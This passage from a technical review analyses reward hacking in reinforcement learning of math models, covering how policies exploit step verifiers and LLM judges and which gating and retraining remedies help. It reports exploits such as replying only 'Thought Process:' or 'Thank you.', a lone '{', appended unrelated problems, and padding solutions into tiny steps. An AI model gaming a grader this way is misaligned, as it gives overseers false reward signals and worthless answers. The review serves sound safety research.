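The search substantially raised scores only for the smallest verifier, where adding a single string tripled them on solutions not used in the search. The larger Skywork verifier's scores changed by about 0.06, and the Qwen verifier's scores were lower with the string the search found than with nothing added.

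The researchers also measured the width of the high-scoring region around each string. At 100 tokens, the region was widest for the Qwen verifier, even though the strings had not raised its scores. Width alone is therefore weak evidence of whether someone can exploit a verifier.

### Training against the verifier

At the third level, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the AIME 2024 problems. The verifier's score was the only reward, and they tracked accuracy separately.

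With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork verifier, the average score climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

With the Qwen verifier, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Like the "Thank you." replies at the end of PURE's verifier-only runs, this sentence contains no mistake for the verifier to detect.

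The policy trained on the Qwen verifier reached a perfect score faster and with emptier text, even though this verifier had looked safer in the first two levels. There it reacted more strongly to most of the damaging edits and resisted the token search. The edit results had hinted at the problem, since the verifier penalised contradictions much more than irrelevance.

### How much of the gain was style

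To find out what the Skywork-trained policy had learned, the researchers rephrased its answers to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again. If the policy had earned its reward through the content of its answers, the new wording should have had little effect on the scores.

The untrained policy's answers averaged 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the rephrased versions 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared with the wording is

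$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

This figure applies only to the Skywork run. The paper's abstract puts it in the same sentence as the scores above 0.9, but the detailed results report a score that high only for the Qwen run, which had hardly any style to remove.

Rephrasing can lower a score for reasons unrelated to training, and the comparison doesn't measure this effect because it has no rephrased answers from the untrained policy. The correction is probably small. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork verifier's score by 0.02, and subtracting the same amount here would reduce the share removed by rephrasing from 43% to 38%. A bigger problem is that the researchers call the other 57% the content component, although with accuracy near zero it can't be mostly correct mathematics. It covers everything that remains after rephrasing,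 which could include longer solutions or a more confident structure.

The estimate also shows the limits of the first level. Rewording barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions but lowered those of the trained policy's answers by 0.169. Training had led the policy to use phrasings that the verifier overrated and that ordinary solutions rarely contain.

### Fluency or errors

The researchers conclude that current step verifiers "function as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", which describes the Skywork run fairly well. Their conclusion is also consistent with a test by Zhang and colleagues, who made the Qwen verifier. In solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step, the small Skywork verifier located the error 26.4% of the time on average.

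The Qwen verifier responds to more than fluency. When the researchers changed the numbers in a question but left the solution, and therefore its fluency, unchanged, the score dropped by 0.85. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the verifier also located the faulty step in 53.9% of flawed solutions with a right final answer, and it scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, against 36.4 for the small Skywork model and 61.9 for GPT-4o. The policy got high scores from it by making no claims that could be wrong, so the fault lies more in what was rewarded than in the verifier's accuracy.

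The difficulty of the problems also matters, because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy can solve almost nothing on AIME and so had little chance of earning reward by reasoning well. Rewarding correct final answers might also have failed to raise accuracy, since too few answers would have earned reward, but the researchers did not run that comparison.

Adding the answer check to the verifier's score would be the obvious repair, but its effect depends on difficulty as well. Suppose an empty reply scores 1.0, an honest attempt scores 0.3, and a correct answer earns a bonus of $c$. If honest attempts succeed with probability $p$, they pay better on average only when

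$$0.3 + p\,c > 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c > \frac{0.7}{p}$$

A bonus of 1.4 is enough at a success rate of 50%, but it has to exceed 70 when the success rate is 1%. The AIME runs are therefore weak evidence of how a mixed reward would perform on problems that the policy can often solve.

Easier problems don't make a verifier safe as the only reward, though. Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH problems using PURE's lowest-score rule. With the verifier trained on human labels, the policy began writing blank or very short replies at around update 30. With the verifier trained without labels, training didn't fail until about update 100. When asked to solve $|2n-7|=3$ after that point, the policy explained that there were two cases, wrote both equations and stopped without solving them.

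### Why a good ranker can be a poor reward

Published verifiers usually come with evidence that they can pick good answers. Skywork reports that its 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, choosing among 64 answers to each MATH problem, beat a majority vote by 0.7 to 2.7 points with three policies. On AIME 2024, its choices ranged from one problem worse than the vote to one better. A string of 100 tokens pushed this same verifier's score above 0.9. The Qwen verifier, choosing among eight answers, averaged 67.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote.

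These results are compatible with the failures in training because the verifier scores different answers in the two uses. Suppose a verifier gives correct answers 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, but gives 1.0 to a certain empty reply, which the untrained policy writes once in 100,000 answers.

Choosing the best of 64 ordinary answers works almost perfectly here. The empty reply can win only if it is among the 64, which has a chance of at most 64 in 100,000, or about one question in 1,560. The empty reply would most likely never appear in a test on 500 questions, so the verifier would look flawless. In general, picking the best of $N$ answers makes any given answer at most $N$ times as likely as it was.

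Training has no such limit. At 512 answers per update, a run samples 100,000 answers in about 200 updates, so it will probably sample the empty reply eventually. If the reply turns up in a GRPO group with three correct answers and four wrong ones, its advantage is +1.61, against +0.75 for each correct answer, so the update reinforces it about twice as strongly. It then appears more often and gets reinforced again. A KL penalty of weight 0.01 wouldn't stop this, because the best policy under that penalty still multiplies the reply's odds relative to a correct answer by $e^{(1.0-0.8)/0.01}$, or about 485 million.

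Gadetsky and colleagues' two verifiers are a real example of this. They performed almost identically when choosing among eight answers, averaging 60.0% and 60.1% over three benchmarks, but only the verifier trained without labels lasted a whole training run as the sole reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Ranking answers is also easier for a verifier than providing a training reward. Zhang and colleagues found that several published models, including the larger Skywork one, gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions. Such a verifier can rank answers well by judging mainly the result, without checking much of the reasoning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly is optimal for choosing the best of $N$, whatever policy wrote them. Policy-gradient training has no equivalent guarantee, partly because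 the update depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

### What a test before training can promise

A robustness test can show that a verifier is unfit to be a reward, but passing one means only that the attacks it tried failed. Wordier steps hardly affected the Qwen verifier in PRM-BiasBench, but when Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, inserted whole redundant steps that left the answer unchanged, the same verifier's score rose by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions. They tested five verifiers on 4,687 solutions and found different weaknesses in each, with the Skywork model most sensitive to the order of the steps. Their edits were fixed in advance, and they note that a policy optimising against the verifier may find others.

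Testing more kinds of attack helps less than one might hope. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove that the share of attack types a tester has found and repaired puts no limit on how bad the worst remaining one is. In a simulation with 576 types, repairing 96% of them still left one with 62% of the original maximum severity. A worst-case guarantee needs two more facts: the largest distance $r$ from any possible attack to a tested one, and a limit $L$ on how fast the damage can grow with distance. If the tested attacks do at most $\varepsilon$ of damage, no attack can do more than

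$$\varepsilon + L\,r$$

For free text, nobody knows how to measure $r$ or $L$ reliably.

Shihab and Afrin also attacked the Qwen verifier itself, by changing a correct solution's final answer to a wrong one and adding text around it. On grade-school problems, 44 of these edits raised the average step score, by up to 0.294, and only one raised the lowest step score. Because every edit started from a complete solution, the test couldn't include a one-sentence reply like the one that beat this verifier in training. The result therefore doesn't establish that the lowest step score is a safe reward.

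Fine-tuning the verifier on the successful attacks reduced the number of problems with a successful attack from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, but the worst remaining attack kept more than half of its original effect. Shihab and Afrin didn't train a policy on the fine-tuned verifier, so its value as a reward is unknown.

*Reward Under Attack* recommends including a short reinforcement learning run in any evaluation. Its results support this advice, since only the training runs exposed the Qwen verifier's worst weakness. The run is easy to interpret when the problems have known answers and the policy can already solve some of them, because accuracy can then rise or fall. If the run shows no problem, that result applies only to the policy and number of updates tested. The Qwen verifier failed within 100 steps, but PURE's verifier-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed no apparent problem until about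 step 270.

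## Letting the final-answer check overrule the step verifier

If the reward adds step scores to the answer check, a wrong answer with high enough step scores can get a higher reward than a right one. VeriGate, which Agrawal and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids this by never using both signals on the same group of answers. It uses the step verifier's scores only when the answer check gives every answer in the group the same result.

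### The gate

The policy writes eight answers to a question, and the final-answer check marks each one right or wrong. If some are right and some wrong, the update is ordinary GRPO, without the step verifier. If all eight are right, there is no update. The update uses the step scores only if all eight are wrong.

That last case is common. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the step verifier at first controls the update on nearly half of the MATH questions.

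When answer $i$ has $S_i$ steps with scores $r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,S_i}$, VeriGate credits step $j$ with the sum of the scores from that step to the end, then normalises over all the steps in the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all these sums. Take two failed answers to 17 + 25 + 38, with invented scores:

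| Answer | Step | Score | Sum from here on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 + 25 = 42 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.72 |
| A | 42 + 38 = 42 + 30 + 8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.34 |
| A | The total is 90 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.89 |
| B | Start with 25 + 38 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.12 |
| B | 25 + 38 = 53, so the total is 70 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.05 |

Plain GRPO would give every step here an advantage of zero. VeriGate makes A's two correct steps more likely and both slips less likely. It also makes B's harmless opening slightly less likely because of what followed it.

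### What the invariance result covers

Agrawal and colleagues prove that some kinds of inflated score earn the policy nothing. Suppose it finds a style that changes every sum for a question in the same way, to $c' = a\,c + b$ with $a > 0$. The mean becomes $a\bar c + b$ and the standard deviation $a\,\sigma(c)$, so

$$\frac{(a\,c_{i,j} + b) - (a\,\bar c + b)}{a\,\sigma(c)} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

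and no advantage changes. Plain GRPO has the same property for any whole-answer reward, since it also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. The result therefore can't explain why VeriGate does better than GRPO with a step verifier's combined score as the reward.

The proof also applies only to the sums. Adding $b$ to every raw score adds $b$ to the sum once for each remaining step, which favours longer answers.

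The invariance also doesn't help when the verifier overrates some steps relative to others. Adding two empty lines that score 0.9 each to the start of answer B changes its sums to 2.5, 1.6, 0.7 and 0.1. The first empty line then gets an advantage of +1.64, compared with +0.91 for the correct opening of A. This is the usual problem with summed returns, and VeriGate still has it whenever every answer is wrong.

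The protection must come from the gate. In groups with both right and wrong answers, padding earns nothing by itself, and it loses reward if it makes the answer wrong, for instance by using up the 512 tokens that the smaller policy was allowed. But the gate protects only while the policy still gets some answers right. If padding learned on hard questions spread until the policy failed easier ones too, the step verifier would decide the reward for more groups, and the policy could learn to pad even more. Agrawal and colleagues do not report this happening.

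### How much the gate contributed

The runs below trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH without a KL penalty. The verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model that in *Reward Under Attack* gave a perfect score to a single empty sentence. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the last column averages six benchmarks.

| Reward | AMC | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check (plain GRPO) | 15.10 | 71.11 | 39.80 | 24.8 |
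| Product of the step scores | 3.61 | 31.16 | 14.20 | 10.0 |
| Product of the step scores, with the gate | 25.30 | 71.00 | 39.60 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 7.23 | 67.70 | 34.00 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without summing future scores | 21.69 | 70.89 | 38.40 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.71 | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.8 |

The gate matters far more than the step-by-step credit. Training on the product score alone ruined the policy, but adding the gate to that score was enough to beat plain GRPO on average. VeriGate's finer step-by-step credit then added about one point.

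The paper's headline gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one are averages of relative improvements, which can be large when the starting score is small. In percentage points, the average rose by 3.0 and 1.6. At 7 billion parameters, AIME rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, which is one more question out of 30 and accounts for about two thirds of the 12%. At 1.5 billion, AMC accounts for about two thirds of the 20%. Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, also averaged 26.6 at that size without a step verifier, and it beat VeriGate on MATH-500 by 2.8 points.

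The larger policy is a weak test of the gate because the ungated product score did it little harm. It scored 92.00% on GSM8K, against 92.33% with plain GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues trained this policy with low-rank adapters, which add small matrices and leave the original weights fixed. This may have limited how far the policy could drift.

In a separate experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on 2,969 MATH questions for which every sampled answer was still wrong after an epoch of GRPO, so the answer check gave no signal. The model's score on GSM8K was 49.43% with plain GRPO, 64.52% with the crude product score and 68.01% with VeriGate. Accuracy on the hard training questions stayed close to zero under all three rewards, so the policies had apparently learned something useful only for easier problems, perhaps just how to lay out a solution.

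Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the answer check to the step scores on every question, without a gate. Increasing the check's weight brought no consistent gain. However, they added the bonus at every step, so a correct ten-step answer received it ten times. This is a poor way to mix the two rewards, and the result provides little evidence about mixes that add the bonus once.

### Checking with a second verifier

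Agrawal and colleagues tested whether higher step scores meant better reasoning by scoring the trained policies' answers with the verifier from *Math-Shepherd*, which had not been used in training.

| Policy trained with | Training verifier | Second verifier | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

The first row is a clear sign of exploitation, since the high score nearly disappears under another verifier. The second row is harder to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues take it as evidence of better reasoning, but the two policies got the same share of answers right. There is also no row for the untrained model or for plain GRPO, so 0.142 may not be an improvement. Length could explain part of the gap too, because the exploiting answers were longer and, elsewhere in the paper, the verifier's reward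 is the product of the step scores, which shrinks with every step scored below 1.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of check throughout training, on medical and scientific questions whose answers a model grades against a list of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the reward rose sharply, while the score from a separate panel of graders improved much less and levelled off. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training grader, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end, though the panel still rejected some of the criteria that the training grader newly credited.

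A second verifier is useful for monitoring because it needs no known answers. But it can detect only those errors of the first verifier that it doesn't share, so a fall in its score is much stronger evidence of a problem than a steady score is evidence that there is none.

### Using the verifier only to find the first error

VeriGate does not use the step verifier when a group contains a right answer. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the verifier on every wrong answer, but only to locate the first mistake. (They are a different team from the Liu, Yu and colleagues who tested reasoning judges.) They argue that nobody can say what score a step should get, whereas the position of the first error is a fact, and ProcessBench measures how well verifiers find it.

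VPPO gives every token of a right answer a return of 1. In a wrong answer, the tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO computes the baseline by averaging the returns within each answer, then averaging those results over the group. In a group of two wrong answers, where the first error comes after 40% of the tokens in one and 20% in the other, the averages are 0.2 and 0.1, so the baseline is 0.15. The tokens before the first error get an advantage of +0.35 and the rest get −0.15, whereas plain GRPO would give every token zero.

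The rule counts the first step scoring below 0.8 as the error. With this threshold, the Qwen verifier located the error exactly in 63.2% of 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench. It stopped too early in 25.0%, which only withholds some reward, and too late in 7.3%, which rewards a mistake. In the remaining 4.5% it found no error, and the rule gave no reward. The same treatment applies to replies such as "Thank you.", in which a verifier finds no error but which the answer check rejects.

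Letting the final-answer check overrule the step verifier didn't stop the policy from gaming the step boundaries. Liu and colleagues asked for numbered steps, and the policy learned to split its work into many small ones. Text before the error was rewarded, so splitting a long step that ended in a mistake let its correct part earn reward. One solution to a short algebra question ran to 26 steps. Liu and colleagues then stopped rewarding the last stretch before the error. Excluding as many tokens as the question contains worked best, though they give no principled reason for that length.

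The table gives average accuracy in per cent over eight benchmarks, with 16 answers per question.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Answer check + average step score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| First-error rule, shortened | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Without the shortening, the first-error rule scored 34.4 on the smallest base model, so the shortening accounted for more than half of the gain on that model. The reward for correct opening steps also has to stay well below the reward for a right answer. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the average score to 33.0, which is worse than using the answer check alone.

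The rule also seems to help with problems that the policy would otherwise never solve. On two years of AIME questions, the chance of at least one right answer in 128 attempts was 3.5, 6.6 and 2.5 points higher than with GRPO. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a solution that needs $H$ correct binary choices in a row, the answer check needs on the order of $2^H/H$ samples and the first-error rule only about $H$, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the proof assumes a verifier that never misplaces the error.

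On 8 of 30 AIME questions, the policy failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the sound part of a failed attempt. This is weaker evidence that failed answers contain valuable beginnings than it seems, because the policy got 32 tries from each beginning, or up to 1,024 per question. The extra tries alone could explain some of the successes.

The first-error rule gives no credit to anything after the mistake, even work that doesn't depend on it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to credit such work when training agents, using a method called DARS that they describe in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. A language model reads each finished attempt and labels which task requirements each step meets, breaks or repairs. If an agent shopping for a lotion picks a body wash, it loses some credit for the right size and scent,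 which depend on the product, but none for the right price. Going back to the lotion restores the lost credit. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, DARS raised the success rate by up to 10 points over GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation. Results got worse when Chen and colleagues replaced the dependency map with a single chain, where each requirement depends on the one before.

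### Centring the scores of wrong answers

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a method, PROGRS, that uses step scores for every answer but treats right and wrong answers differently. PROGRS averages an answer's step scores, with a deduction if they fluctuate, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Before adding a wrong answer's score, it subtracts the mean score of all the wrong answers in the group, while right answers keep their full score.

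In one example, the policy had to maximise an expression in four positive numbers. It assumed without justification that all four were equal and got 3/4 instead of $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, about 0.81. The working was tidy and scored 0.736. The wrong answers in the group averaged 0.643, so after centring this one got a bonus of only 0.093.

Trained using PROGRS with eight answers per question, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 74.9% on MATH-500. DAPO with the answer check alone reached 68.4% with eight answers and 69.7% with 16. Without centring, PROGRS fell to 67.8%. With four answers per question, centring only the wrong answers' scores gave 74.1%, while subtracting a single mean from the scores of all answers gave 63.8%.

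Rezaei Ravari and colleagues explain that centring leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy. That would be true of a constant subtracted from every answer. Theirs applies to wrong answers only, and for $G$ answers $o_i$ to a question $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)\Big] = G\,\nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong})$$

which is generally not zero. Subtracting a positive multiple of this sum pushes the policy away from wrong answers, so the centring strengthens the answer check. This fits the results better than noise reduction does, since the single shared mean, which really does work like a baseline, did badly. It also leaves open how much the ranking among wrong answers contributes.

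With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS scored higher than the better DAPO run on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%) but lower on AMC 2023 (57.0% against 66.0%).

### Grading only the right answers

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse of VeriGate, using the learned scores only to rank correct answers against one another. Its grader is a language model that sees a reference solution and scores the whole answer 0, 0.5 or 1. This isn't a step verifier, but its scores must likewise be combined with the final-answer check.

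Training Qwen2.5-7B with the grader's score as the only reward led to collapse. Accuracy on the competition problems in OlympiadBench rose to 44.0%, then fell to 2.4% as the answers grew longer and the reward reached its maximum. Multiplying the score by the answer check prevented the collapse, but accuracy peaked at 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% reached with the answer check alone. PAPO, which normalises the grader's scores among the correct answers and adds the result to the usual advantage, reached 51.3%. When Tan and colleagues replaced the grader's scores with random ones, the policy did worse than plain GRPO, so the gain depended on real information in the scores.

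Much of that information comes from groups in which every answer is right. VeriGate leaves these groups alone because it treats them as already solved. Late in training, 69% of answers had zero advantage under the answer check, compared with about 44% under PAPO.

The answer check doesn't fully overrule the grader here. Suppose six of eight answers are right, and the grader scores five of them 1 and the sixth 0.5. The sixth gets +0.58 for being right and −2.24 for its lower score, for a total of −1.66. A wrong answer gets −1.73, so the update discourages a correct but slightly untidy solution almost as strongly as a wrong one.

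### A known answer for every question

All these methods need the correct answer to every training question, because they sort the policy's answers into right and wrong before using any learned score. PURE's mixed runs checked answers to only a tenth of the problems, but training was less stable than it first appeared. VeriGate and similar methods can use a step verifier to make questions with known answers more useful for training, but they can't extend training to questions without them, such as most proofs.

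Methods that let the final-answer check overrule the step verifier also inherit the check's mistakes. If the check rejects the only correct answer in a group because of unusual notation, VeriGate treats the whole group as wrong and falls back on the step scores. Under the first-error rule, a sound solution that the check rejects gets no reward, because the verifier finds no error to mark where the rewarded part ends.

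For tasks without checkable answers, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues suggest sorting the answers by other means, including feedback from tools or a learned evaluator. But the policy could exploit a learned evaluator, just as it can exploit a step verifier. If it found a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts, the group would count as mixed and the gate would apply ordinary GRPO, which would reinforce that answer without any check by the step verifier.

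## Verifiers that write out their judgement

Questions without a known answer, such as most proofs, need a grader that can judge the argument itself. To do this, a generative verifier reads the question and the solution, writes an assessment, and ends with a verdict that the trainer turns into a reward. Most of the verifiers described so far were score-only (papers often call them discriminative), so they produced a number without writing an assessment.

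Policies have fooled generative verifiers with unrelated solved problems, stock opening phrases and even a single curly bracket, although there were good reasons to expect these verifiers to be harder to exploit. A verifier that redoes a calculation in writing can catch a slip in a fluent solution. It can also read the whole answer before judging it, so it should reject the "Thank you." that earned high scores from PURE's verifier. A trainer can sample several assessments and take a vote, and people can read the verifier's reasons.

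### Step labels from a vote

*ScalePRM* trains a generative step verifier without human labels or known answers. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times, marking each step right or wrong and explaining why. For each solution, the researchers took a majority vote on every step and kept one assessment whose marks all matched the vote. They trained the verifier on about 63,000 of these assessments.

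Voting made the labels more accurate. On 788 steps that the researchers marked by hand, the vote agreed with them 89% of the time, while a single check agreed 76% of the time. A verifier trained on the voted assessments scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 59.8 for one trained on single checks. Showing the checking model the correct answer helped less than voting, with a score of 63.2. According to the paper, this is because a model that knows the answer tends to pass flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and to fault sound steps in solutions that don't.

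A second version of the verifier, which marks the steps without giving reasons, scored higher, at 67.5. The Qwen verifier scored 73.5, more than either version, yet it gave a perfect score to one empty sentence in *Reward Under Attack*, so neither version's score is much evidence that it is safe to use as a reward.

### Four rewards from one verifier

The researchers first fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 113,000 worked solutions so that it put its steps and answer inside tags. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with 16 answers per problem. The table shows the four rewards they built from the verifier that writes reasons, and the exploit each one led to until they added a safeguard. Accuracy is the average percentage over MATH-500 and two years of AIME. With the answer check as the reward, accuracy reached 38.0%.

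| Reward | Exploit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict on the whole solution | Appending a solved problem | 41.1 |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of steps marked right | Splitting the work into tiny steps | Lowest of the four |
| Verdict, applied only to steps whose marks agree with it | Splitting the work into tiny steps | 44.0 |
| 80% verdict, 20% step marks divided by the number of steps | Putting everything into one step | 41.2 |

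Under the first reward, the policy learned to attempt the problem, give an answer, and then add and solve a different, easier problem. In one ​case, it answered 2.5 instead of 204 when asked how many minutes a walk took, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the verifier gave it full marks. Accuracy fell to nearly zero. The policy reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 updates with both versions of the step verifier, while a third version, which gave only a verdict, was not exploited until about update 400. Written reasons therefore did not prevent this exploit. A format rule fixed the problem by giving zero reward unless the solution had exactly one answer and nothing after it.

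Splitting a solution into more steps increases the second reward by reducing the penalty for each step marked wrong. One such step lowers the reward by 0.04 in a ten-step solution, but by only 0.01 in a forty-step one. On a problem about number bases, the policy used 19 steps at update 80 and 39 at update 270, and gave the same correct answer both times.

The third reward was meant to avoid punishing good steps in failed solutions. It applies a negative advantage only to the steps marked wrong and a positive advantage only to the steps marked right. But the verifier performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong. If it rejects a solution without marking any step wrong, the rule removes the whole penalty, so the update doesn't discourage that solution.

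### Better than the answer check

*ScalePRM* reports 47.4% accuracy over six benchmarks with the verifier that writes reasons and 43.9% with the answer check, based on one answer per question. The next table adds averages over 16 answers per question, which are less noisy. Its last column leaves out the three competition sets with few questions.

| Reward | Six benchmarks, one answer | Six benchmarks, 16 answers | Three largest, 16 answers |
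|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5 | 34.6 | 47.9 |
| Answer check | 43.9 | 41.4 | 51.2 |
| Step marks without reasons | 44.1 | 40.3 | 50.6 |
| Step marks with reasons | 47.4 | 45.2 | 53.1 |

The lead over the answer check persists with more samples, though it shrinks to about two points on the larger benchmarks. Writing out its reasons made the verifier slightly worse at finding errors on ProcessBench but clearly better as a reward. Random rewards, which can improve Qwen2.5-Math models, brought no improvement in a control run.

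The 47.4% result came from a run that used the first reward, which combines the final verdict with the format rule and includes no step score. The step marks mattered only because the verifier wrote them before reaching its verdict. The result is therefore stronger evidence for careful checking of whole solutions than for step-level rewards. Some of the gain may also come from the labels, which were supplied by Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than the policy, while the answer-check run had no comparable help.

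Voting worked for making labels but failed as a direct reward. When the policy was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, it at first did as well as it did with the answer check as the reward, but it collapsed after 150 updates because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Judges that accept "Thought process:"

Judging should be much easier when the judge is given the correct answer, since it only has to compare the model's answer with it. Trainers use such judges because rule-based checks miss correct answers written in unusual notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which rule-based checks rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more when a stronger model had written the answers.

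In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, using verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the reward. The judge saw the question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and replied yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and the judge rated about 90% of its responses correct.

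Zhao and colleagues then gave ten near-empty responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages. The figures are the percentage of questions on which the judge accepted the response.

| Judge | "Thought process:" on GSM8K | "Thought process:" on MATH | All ten responses, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
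| Llama-3-70B | 86.5 | 88.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9 | 87.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6 | 23.8 | 12.4 |
| o1 | 34.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this. On real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human markers almost as closely as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement).

These judges gave verdicts without explanations, so Zhao and colleagues also tried asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error on general-knowledge questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised its error on GSM8K from 87.6% to 95.5%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average error over all five sets rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

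Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked better. Qwen2.5-72B then accepted none of the near-empty responses on GSM8K and 2.8% on MATH. The researchers suspect that large judges, when given the question, solve it themselves and compare their own answer, rather than the response, with the reference. Removing the question helped less on open-ended questions, where the error rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1% and where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

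### Retraining the judge

The other remedy was to train the judge on examples of empty answers. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them all wrong. A typical one is just a statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average". They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The new judge accepted 0.1% of the near-empty responses, none of which had appeared in its training data, and its agreement with human markers matched GPT-4o's.

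However, most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. The base model accepted 12.6%, while an existing judge trained from it on those examples alone accepted 1.1%. The added sentences mainly lowered the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%. All these tests used fixed responses, not a policy that keeps searching for new ones.

Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a judge easier to exploit. Their reward applied a rule-based check first and used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge only for answers that the rules rejected. With an untrained judge, the policy's best average over six benchmarks was 57.3%, against 55.0% with rules alone. Fine-tuning made the judge better at classifying ordinary answers, but the policy's best average with this judge was only 55.6%. After about 450 updates, the training reward rose sharply while the reward according to GPT-4o fell steeply, because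 the policy was exploiting the judge by writing a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish.

A score-only judge did better. In Huang and colleagues' fixed tests, none of the main attacks fooled xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict directly, more than 1.1% of the time, while some attacks fooled the fine-tuned generative judge about a third of the time. In training, xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The researchers argue that an attacker can steer the text a judge writes before its verdict. An answer that opens with a claim of authority can lead the judge to begin its reasoning by agreeing. This reverses the original argument for written judgements, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, since xVerify also had different training data.

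The prompt also matters. In Huang and colleagues' tests, symbols such as "{" fooled Qwen2.5-72B only 0.4% of the time, whereas they usually worked in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Huang and colleagues' prompt for general-purpose judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense.

### Which flaw a policy finds

The untrained judge in these experiments had plenty of flaws too. It accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, yet the policy never exploited it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, too, a language-model judge did no measurable harm. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such differences by looking at the policy as well as the judge. Training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces the relevant text and the judge then rewards it. They call the expected number of such rewards per update the exposure:

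$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers sampled per update, and $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that fit the pattern. FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern.

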